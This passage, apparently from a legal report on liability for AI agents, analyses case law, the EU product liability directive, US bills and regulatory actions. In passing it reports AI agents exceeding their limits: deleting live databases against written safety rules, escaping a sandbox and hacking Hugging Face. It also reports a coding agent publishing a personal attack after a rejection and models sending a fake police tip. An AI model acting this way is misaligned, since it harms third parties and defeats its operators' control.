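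The main objection to vicarious liability, raised by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, is that software isn't a legal person. It therefore has no duties to breach and commits no wrong for which a deployer could be liable. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) add in *Operational Agency* that vicarious liability can fail where a user lacks the right and ability to supervise what the agent does, although their example comes from copyright law, which has its own version of the doctrine.

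Mukherjee and Chang also give a historical example that weakens the objection. Roman law didn't recognise slaves as legal persons, yet it let creditors sue a master over a slave's business dealings. The master was liable in full for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed. A legislature could likewise make deployers liable for their agents without making the agents legal persons. But this would be a new rule, and courts would still need a standard for judging what the agent did, possibly the conduct of a careful human in the same job.

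### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched American case uses the word "agent" in a way that could confuse the issue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), all of them rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone had opened his file. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, claiming discrimination based on race, age and disability.

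In July 2024 the court let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. It later struck out a claim that Workday was a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added the claim without permission (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

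The alleged agent is therefore Workday, a company that people can sue, not its software. The case also rests on discrimination statutes that expressly mention an employer's agents, so it may have little effect on negligence claims. It matters here because a vendor that takes over a decision from its customers' staff may be directly liable to the people affected.

The court hasn't yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants to bring the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse permission for other group claims that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The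 judge will hear the request to break up the group on 9 March 2027, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

### Dividing fault by reading the log

Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to find the step that caused the harm, then ask how that step related to what the user wanted. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, and ordinary product rules apply. In collaborative planning, the person may set a goal and let the agent choose the means, or the agent may give advice and leave the person to act. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something that nobody asked for.

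Each type has a counterpart in existing law. Yao compares an agent whose user sets only the goal to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility for a harmful method then tends to shift to the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers. Drift resembles what lawyers call a frolic, as when a delivery driver abandons the route for a personal errand and the employer is no longer liable. In Yao's framework, the user is not liable for drift, and the developer faces strict product liability.

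Yao would also require the agent to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences. In one of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack after its code was rejected. The person running the agent had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it was published. Yao would make that person's liability depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The company that built or deployed the system could still be mainly responsible if the system let the agent publish such claims without review.

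The salon deletion would probably count as collaborative planning, since deleting records was a bad way to pursue the engineer's real goal of clearing out test data. The next question is who let the agent do something irreversible without confirmation, and here it was the firm, which had turned the prompts off. Yao says that a user's informed and specific choice of an autonomous mode can increase their share of the fault. A firm that had only kept a new default would have a stronger defence.

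The comparison with contractors could let a firm reduce its liability by supervising its agent less, because it makes users less responsible for methods they don't control. Yao's treatment of autonomous modes limits this, but mainly where the firm made a knowing choice. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against court outcomes, and that users may get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. The companies most likely to be sued usually keep the logs, so Yao proposes that courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled them.

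### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *Liability for AI Agents*, and more briefly in an essay for *Lawfare*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing law can handle most of these cases with some adjustments. Herbosch starts from the principle that liability should usually fall on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, and thinks that for AI agents this is generally the developer. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. Outsiders also struggle to find or fix defects in such complex systems.

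Users become more responsible as they become better able to judge the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on the tool anyway shouldn't be able to put all the blame on the developer. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to use AI from people who are exposed to it unknowingly, such as a patient whose hospital uses it. The allergic salon client was exposed unknowingly and could have done little to avoid the risk created by the software firm's agent.

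Where a company has removed approval, the deployer may often be able to avoid the harm most easily. The developer of a coding agent doesn't know which of a customer's passwords opens a live database, but the customer does and can withhold it from the agent in minutes. This is consistent with Herbosch's principle, but the general preference for developer liability therefore doesn't settle the salon case. The case for holding the developer liable would be stronger if it had hidden the change of default, or if its reviewer missed a type of command that the developer had promised to block.

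Herbosch worries that too much liability could delay useful technology, because developers can't charge today's customers for benefits that society will receive later. Herbosch therefore argues that society should bear part of the risk in some cases. But if a court denies a client's claim, the client alone bears the loss. A public compensation fund would spread it more fairly.

Even a sensible division of responsibility does little for victims who can't prove what went wrong. Herbosch notes that the EU considered making courts presume a causal link once a victim had shown fault and harm, but never adopted the proposal.

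### "Users can check for themselves"

A company that removes a check may argue that somebody else could have caught the mistake. Google made a version of this argument in Germany after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court rejected the argument and ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026).

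Google argued that users of its AI summaries could follow the links and knew they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The court replied that a listener's ability to disprove a statement with more research doesn't normally free the speaker from liability. German courts apply the same principle to newspaper headlines that people read without turning to the article. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. A deployer that promotes its agent's speed would face the same difficulty if it argued that its customers should have checked each result.

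The people harmed by the false claims were also not the ones who could have checked the summaries. Similarly, the firm's engineer could have read the command, but that wouldn't help the allergic client.

This was an interim injunction, however, and the publishers didn't receive damages. The German rule it was based on doesn't require fault, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check began only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal.

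### Blaming the nearest human

Human approval can protect the companies involved by providing a person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if that person had little control over it.

An engineer who approves a bad command after dozens of harmless ones fits this description well. The engineer's employer would normally pay the damages, so the approval legally benefits mainly the developer, which can argue that a person saw the command and allowed it. Removing approval takes away that argument, but the developer may then blame whoever gave the instruction or turned off the approval prompts.

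Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when the AI can't be liable. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. In the first phase, participants divided the fault by percentage between the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had built and deployed it. In the second, they learned that the AI wasn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and could change their answers.

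The data-loss scenario resembles the salon case. A restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent deletes old files without asking, and most of them belong to an electronics shop that shares the server. The shop loses $100,000. Its owner had ignored two emails recommending free backups. Here, the restaurant owner is the deployer and the company that built the agent is the developer.

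Among the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both scenarios, 36% put some blame on the AI in at least one of them. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". This participant saw the missing approval step as the agent's failure and gave the developer no separate blame.

How often blame shifted from the AI to the victim or the deployer in the second phase depends on how one thinks the AI's share should have been reassigned. Suppose a participant first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. If the developer should answer for its AI, its share should rise to 55%. By that standard, some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the deployer in 71 of 97 responses (73%). But a participant might simply scale up the other three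 shares, to about 12% for the victim, 47% for the developer and 41% for the deployer. Compared with that proportional split, the victim or the deployer took on extra blame at the developer's expense in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

The lower figure is better evidence that people favour the developer, because it doesn't assume that the developer should take all of the AI's blame. But no comparison group divided the fault twice under the same rules, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency. The participants also read short summaries alone, while real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other. The experiment didn't vary whether a person had to approve the agent's actions, so it can't show whether jurors punish a deployer for removing that requirement.

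Such shifts could still cost a victim a lot. One participant who started with the percentages above raised the victim's share of the blame from 10% to 25%. In most American states, that would reduce the compensation for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000. If blame moves to the deployer instead, the deployer's retained share rises, but the victim may still lose out if the deployer is a small business that can't pay.

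Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. The victim could then collect the whole award from any one of them. Jurors might invent some fault for a rich developer so that the victim gets paid, but few participants in the third phase did anything like this. Of 258 responses from people who had learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 crossed the cut-off, one of them to the victim's disadvantage. The proposal would not have helped in the 23 responses where the AI's blame moved only to the victim, because courts deduct the victim's share of the fault before anyone pays.

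## Product liability, new statutes and government enforcement

The allergic salon client could also sue the developer of the coding agent, arguing that the agent was a defective product. The client doesn't need a contract with the developer, because a manufacturer can be liable to anyone its product injures. Product liability is nominally strict, so the client would have to prove a defect and an injury but not carelessness. In practice, American courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether the maker should have chosen a safer one, so much of the argument is still about reasonable care.

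### Defective designs and missing warnings

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The firm says claimants could argue that an agent was defectively designed, lacked adequate safeguards or came without proper warnings. Florida's attorney general has already used this theory against OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit also cautions that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once the industry settles on common safeguards.

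In many states, the client would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Under one California test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the client, who knows nothing about how the agent works.

A developer must also warn about risks it can foresee. Anthropic tells people to bypass permission checks only on isolated machines, so a claim that it gave no warning about that mode would be hard to win. A developer that changed a default without clear notice would face a greater risk of liability. Many states presume that people would have read and followed an adequate warning, though the way people treat approval prompts suggests that many would not. A warning usually doesn't excuse a danger that the developer could have removed through a design change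 at reasonable cost.

### Is an agent a product?

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts disagree about whether it covers software. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and fell seriously ill, because their complaint was about the ideas in the book. In 2020 another appeals court refused to apply New Jersey's product liability law to an algorithm that scored defendants for bail decisions. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed, and distinguished that design from the ideas the chatbot expressed.

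That distinction should make it easier to treat an agent as a product than to treat a chatbot as one, because a salon that loses its records isn't complaining about anything the agent expressed. The developer's better argument may be that the agent is a service, since customers rent it and the developer keeps changing it. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would settle the question by treating AI as a product, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* If a court decided that the agent wasn't a product, the client could still sue the developer for negligence.

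The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose its product's parts in advance. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that one company's agent may now pick another company's agent while working. A court would then have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it never selected.

### Purely financial losses

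Product liability, like negligence, limits recovery for purely financial losses. Under the economic loss rule, someone who suffers only financial harm from a defective product usually has to rely on a contract. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in 1986 to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, so the companies operating the ships could not recover their repair costs or lost income in tort.

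The same rule would probably apply to the salons' lost sales, leaving them with their capped claim against the software firm. The rule doesn't bar claims for damage to property other than the product itself, and a customer's database isn't part of the agent. But courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether data count as tangible property.

### Approval switched off by default

No court seems to have decided whether shipping an agent with human approval off by default is a design defect. The answer probably depends on what the developer provides in place of that approval.

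Suppose a developer's customers run 100,000 agent actions, including 500 deletions from live databases. As in the earlier negligence example, one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and causes $100,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50,000. Automated review at a hypothetical price of 5 cents per action would cost $5,000 and, with an 89% catch rate, prevent $44,500 of expected harm. A developer that shipped the agent with no check would therefore be in a weak legal position.

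The claim is harder to make against a developer whose default already includes automated review. About $5,500 of expected harm would remain, and asking a person to approve all 100,000 actions would cost $200,000 at $2 each. A claimant should therefore propose a narrower design, in which the agent asks only before deleting from live databases, at a cost of $1,000. If an attentive person caught half of the remaining mistakes, this design would prevent $2,750 of harm, more than it costs. If people were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would prevent less than $300.

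The claimant could strengthen the argument by pointing to Amazon's Kiro, which is already on the market and refers doubtful actions to the user. This makes it difficult for a competitor to argue that such a design is impractical. The developer would reply that people approve many of the harmful actions an automated reviewer refers to them, as they did in Yan's experiment. It could also say that only the customer knows which database is live, but that argument is weaker if the developer could have let customers mark a database as live and made the agent ask before acting on it.

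### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or rent it over a network, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

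The 1985 directive will continue to govern older products. Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, so a European claim about that version may still come under the old rules, under which it is less certain that software is a product. If a later update increases the risk in a way the developer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, the updated software can count as newly marketed and so could come under the new rules.

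A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble's examples include a machine operator who isn't concentrating. An engineer who approves a deletion without reading the command is similarly inattentive, so a developer whose only safeguard is an approval prompt can't assume that the engineer's lapse will free it from liability.

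For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, the directive also has courts consider whether it failed to do so. This might apply to an automated reviewer. Failing to catch one deletion would be weak evidence of a defect by itself, since nobody can reasonably expect a reviewer to catch everything, but a developer that advertised its reviewer as safer than it was would raise the public's expectations. The directive also prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

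A developer can escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be of little use against a claim about known weaknesses in automated review, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published their miss rates. A developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later update it supplied, such as one that turned off a check people were entitled to expect.

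### Who pays the injured client

Under the directive, the salon software firm is a manufacturer too, because it sells software. The client could argue that the public expects an appointment system not to lose allergy notes. If a court agreed that the system was defective, the firm would be liable even if it had acted reasonably in turning off approval for its coding agent. The firm's retained share would then be higher than under negligence.

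If the agent was also defective, the two companies would be jointly and severally liable, which protects the client if the software firm is too small to pay. The companies can then try to recover from each other under national law. If the developer is based outside the EU, the client can claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

The developer couldn't reduce what it owes the client by blaming the engineer who turned off the prompts, because a third party's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect. It could argue that the agent was safe as shipped and became dangerous only through misuse, but a developer that offers a setting to bypass every check would struggle to show that it couldn't foresee someone using it. The client's own fault can reduce the award, for example if the client didn't mention an allergy when the stylist asked.

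Turning off the prompts probably wouldn't make the software firm the legal manufacturer of the agent as well. A company takes on that role if it substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee it. That assessment should cover a setting the developer built.

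### What a business can't claim

The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company can't use it to recover its own losses. A sole trader, as a natural person, could claim for an injury or for damage to a work van also used for family trips. But the directive doesn't cover the loss of data the trader uses for work, even if the trader also uses them privately.

This excludes much of the harm that coding agents have caused so far. PocketOS is a business and its live database held professional data, so the directive would not have given it a claim against the developer for the loss. The same would be true of Lemkin's company if he had lost its database permanently.

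| Loss | Strict product liability in the US | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Client's hospital stay | Possible, if the agent is a product | Covered |
| Salons' lost records | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Salons' lost sales | Usually not recoverable | Not covered |
| Client's wasted trip to a missing appointment | Usually not recoverable | Not covered |
| Home user's family photos, deleted by an agent | Doubtful | Covered, unless the user can restore them at no cost |

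Each claimant would still have to establish a defect. The directive leaves in place any other claims businesses may have under national law or their contracts. A contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, so the cap in the software firm's terms wouldn't affect the client.

### Getting the logs

An injured person rarely has the records needed to show what an agent did. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant must compile for the purpose. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. For the salon client, the useful records would include the agent's log, its permission settings and the reviewer's decision on the deletion.

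A product is presumed defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, such as a glass bottle exploding in normal use. To most people, an agent that deletes a live database when asked to remove test data looks like it has malfunctioned. The developer might answer that agents are known to misjudge occasionally, so whether such errors count as obvious malfunctions could lead to a lot of litigation.

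Courts can also relax the standard of proof if the claimant shows that the case's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely and that it likely caused the harm. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to prove this difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

The EU dropped its proposal to ease proof in fault-based AI claims, so the presumptions in product liability law give injured people a reason to sue over the product instead. Those presumptions won't help a client if the agent worked as well as anyone could expect and the mistake was the deployer's choice of permissions, unless the deployer's own product was also defective.

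### Whether national laws will be ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by the summer of 2026. Twelve more, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared draft laws, and the remaining twelve were less far along. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

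A directive binds governments, so an injured person can't normally enforce it against a private company in a country that misses the deadline. Courts there would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. Injured people may therefore get the new rights at different times in different countries.

The rules on evidence are the hardest to fit into national law. Germany's draft follows the directive closely, but the *PLD Implementation Tracker* describes the disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, business groups have asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. They fear that differences between countries will lead to more litigation.

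### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, removes one defence in civil cases. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The salon client would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The software firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that it didn't cause the injury, or that the developer or the stylist was more to blame. The firm couldn't use the defence that the agent acted by itself, but it might be able to use some of the same evidence to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do.

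The ban should still make a difference when a jury divides the fault. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues' study, a participant gave 15% of the blame to the AI. A defendant in California can ask the jury to assign that 15% to another person or company, but not to the software, which has no money. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't settle how companies should share the blame when their agents cause harm together.

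Colorado included a fault-sharing rule in the 2026 law that replaced its AI Act. In most Colorado tort cases, each defendant already pays only its own percentage of the damages. This protects a developer from paying a careless deployer's share, but it can leave the victim without full compensation. If a deployer with no money is 70% at fault for a $100,000 injury and the developer is 30% at fault, the victim collects $30,000 under a purely proportional rule. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe the full $100,000.

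### Bills in Congress

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would make it easier to hold developers responsible under federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would expose both operators and developers to civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills.

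The bill targets incidents like the Hugging Face breach. It would probably not cover the PocketOS deletion, where the agent used a working access token and nobody described the result as hacking. Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The salon client would then have less need to argue about alternative designs.

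Strict liability for developers could weaken deployers' incentive to take precautions. If the developer pays for a deletion that the deployer could have prevented by withholding a password, the deployer has less reason to withhold it. The developer could respond by charging careless customers more or recovering money from them. Unless it does, a law that raises the developer's retained share may lower that of the firm that removed human approval.

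### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to keep people involved, but it doesn't require human approval of each action. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

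How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. The Act requires human confirmation before action mainly for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage, where two people usually have to verify a match. Otherwise, a company could comply by monitoring an agent, provided the monitor could stop it in time.

The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The requirement is sensible, but results from Anthropic's testers suggest it may not be enough.

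Most coding agents aren't high-risk under the Act. The category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that rejected job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the salon firm's agent would not. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys, to 2 August 2028.

The delay also temporarily weakens the new product liability rules. A claimant can ask a court to presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement. But the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems won't apply until nearly a year after the directive takes effect, so until then someone injured by such a system can't use a breach of those duties to seek the presumption.

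### Regulators investigate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The agency was looking for unfair or deceptive practices, according to an ABC News report cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026).

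The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doesn't accept that an agent can go "rogue" in a way that relieves a company of responsibility. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He said that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what someone told it to do.

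That isn't true of every incident. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke the company's written safety rules, although it used only access it already had. OpenAI's agents also left a sandbox meant to contain them. But Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the agent having followed instructions, because somebody chose the agent's permissions and decided whether it had to ask for approval before acting.

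Ferguson's record suggests he would limit developers' liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service whose tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company isn't liable merely because somebody could misuse its product. But he supported a case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of deceiving customers about what its AI could do.

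On that approach, a company would risk enforcement if it promised that a person approved every sensitive action and then dropped the approval step without saying so. A company that never made the promise would be safer, which gives firms a reason to say little about how they supervise their agents. The FTC also can't usually obtain civil penalties for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An investigation may still be expensive, but it doesn't automatically make the company bear much of the loss.

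### California's case against OpenAI

California went from investigating OpenAI to suing it within weeks. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for information in an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, and his department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the community shares.

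The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", not the act of a rogue AI, because it alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and gave investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI may have good answers to some of these allegations. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

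California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay restitution, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted were one violation by both defendants, they would pay $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the computing time for OpenAI's own investigation cost. If the court instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $5 billion.

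Hugging Face might not receive any of this money. Civil penalties go to public bodies, and restitution returns money or property that a defendant improperly obtained. The cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators is a different kind of loss, which Hugging Face would normally have to claim for itself.

### The White House prefers lawsuits to rules

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability in place of much AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland,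 2026).

On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The warning came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The warning is not a law, so victims can't enforce it.

Lawyers doubt that existing law can support this policy. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when nobody told the agent to break in. The law is easier to apply when a company intends its agent to enter a system. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed to it, even though the account holders had. The case is on appeal.

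Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is warning about possible gaps, since negligence and product liability don't require criminal intent. But there are few precedents on how careful a company has to be. Eastland also reports that it is unsettled whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay.

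Liability also works better when courts have rules to apply. Under the EU directive, breach of a safety rule can create a presumption that the product was defective, and American courts often treat breach of a safety statute as negligence or as evidence of it. Without a rule on when an agent must ask before deleting data, a jury would have to decide after the accident what the company should have done, with help from the parties' paid expert witnesses.

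## Promises, purchases and payments made by agents

An AI agent can also cost a company money by agreeing to something, such as a refund for a customer or an order for far too much stock. If the agreement binds the company, the company bears the loss from letting the agent act without human approval. Otherwise, whoever relied on the agent bears it.

### The refund Air Canada's chatbot offered

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the claim for the reduced fare, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

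Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's small claims tribunal. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

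The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false or misleading information that someone reasonably relies on. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Because the claim depended on carelessness, and the tribunal did not decide that the chatbot's offer was a contract, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a defence. A better-prepared company might also produce its contract terms, which Air Canada relied on but never produced.

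Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, 15 months after the flights. Many customers would have given up. If 100 passengers had overpaid by C$650 each and ten had claimed, the airline would have refunded C$6,500 and kept C$58,500. It would have had little financial reason to check the chatbot's answers.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American law accepted contracts made without human review long before today's AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two companies' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. The term covers software that acts without a person's review, from a simple reordering program to an AI agent. Under the same section, a person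 can also form a contract with a company by dealing with its software.

According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from a company's decision to program and use the machine. A company therefore can't escape an order merely because nobody approved it. The Act treats the software as the company's tool, so it avoids an objection raised against vicarious liability, that software isn't a legal person. The Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct.

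UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. This one attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. An unexpected result alone doesn't change who the action is attributed to. The model law doesn't affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system.

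### A thousand bottles instead of ten

Suppose a salon owner asks a purchasing agent to reorder 10 bottles of shampoo at $8 each. The agent orders 1,000, and the wholesaler's software accepts the order without anyone at either business reading it. The bill is $8,000 instead of $80.

The order probably binds the salon under both the American Act and the model law, but the salon may owe much less than $8,000. If it refuses the 990 extra bottles and the wholesaler can resell them, the wholesaler can usually claim only its lost profit or any fall in the price. At a profit of $2 a bottle, the lost profit would be at most $1,980.

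The salon has a better case if the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake, perhaps because the salon had ordered 10 bottles a month for three years. American contract law can let a buyer cancel if it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption and the seller had reason to know of the mistake. But the buyer cannot cancel on this ground if it took on the risk of the mistake, and the wholesaler would argue that the salon did so by letting an agent order unsupervised.

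Under an optional article of the model law, the wholesaler can't rely on the order if the salon could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the salon didn't expect it. The first condition may become harder to meet as such mistakes become better known. According to UNCITRAL's guide, information about how the system works may be relevant, so a developer's warning that its agent sometimes gets quantities wrong could count against the salon. The two businesses can agree that the article won't apply.

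If the wholesaler has no human reviewer either, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced it in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew up to the time of the trades and held the trades binding. Under that approach, a seller could benefit from removing its own reviewer, because nobody would be left to notice a buyer's mistake. A test of what the seller *should* have known reduces that advantage.

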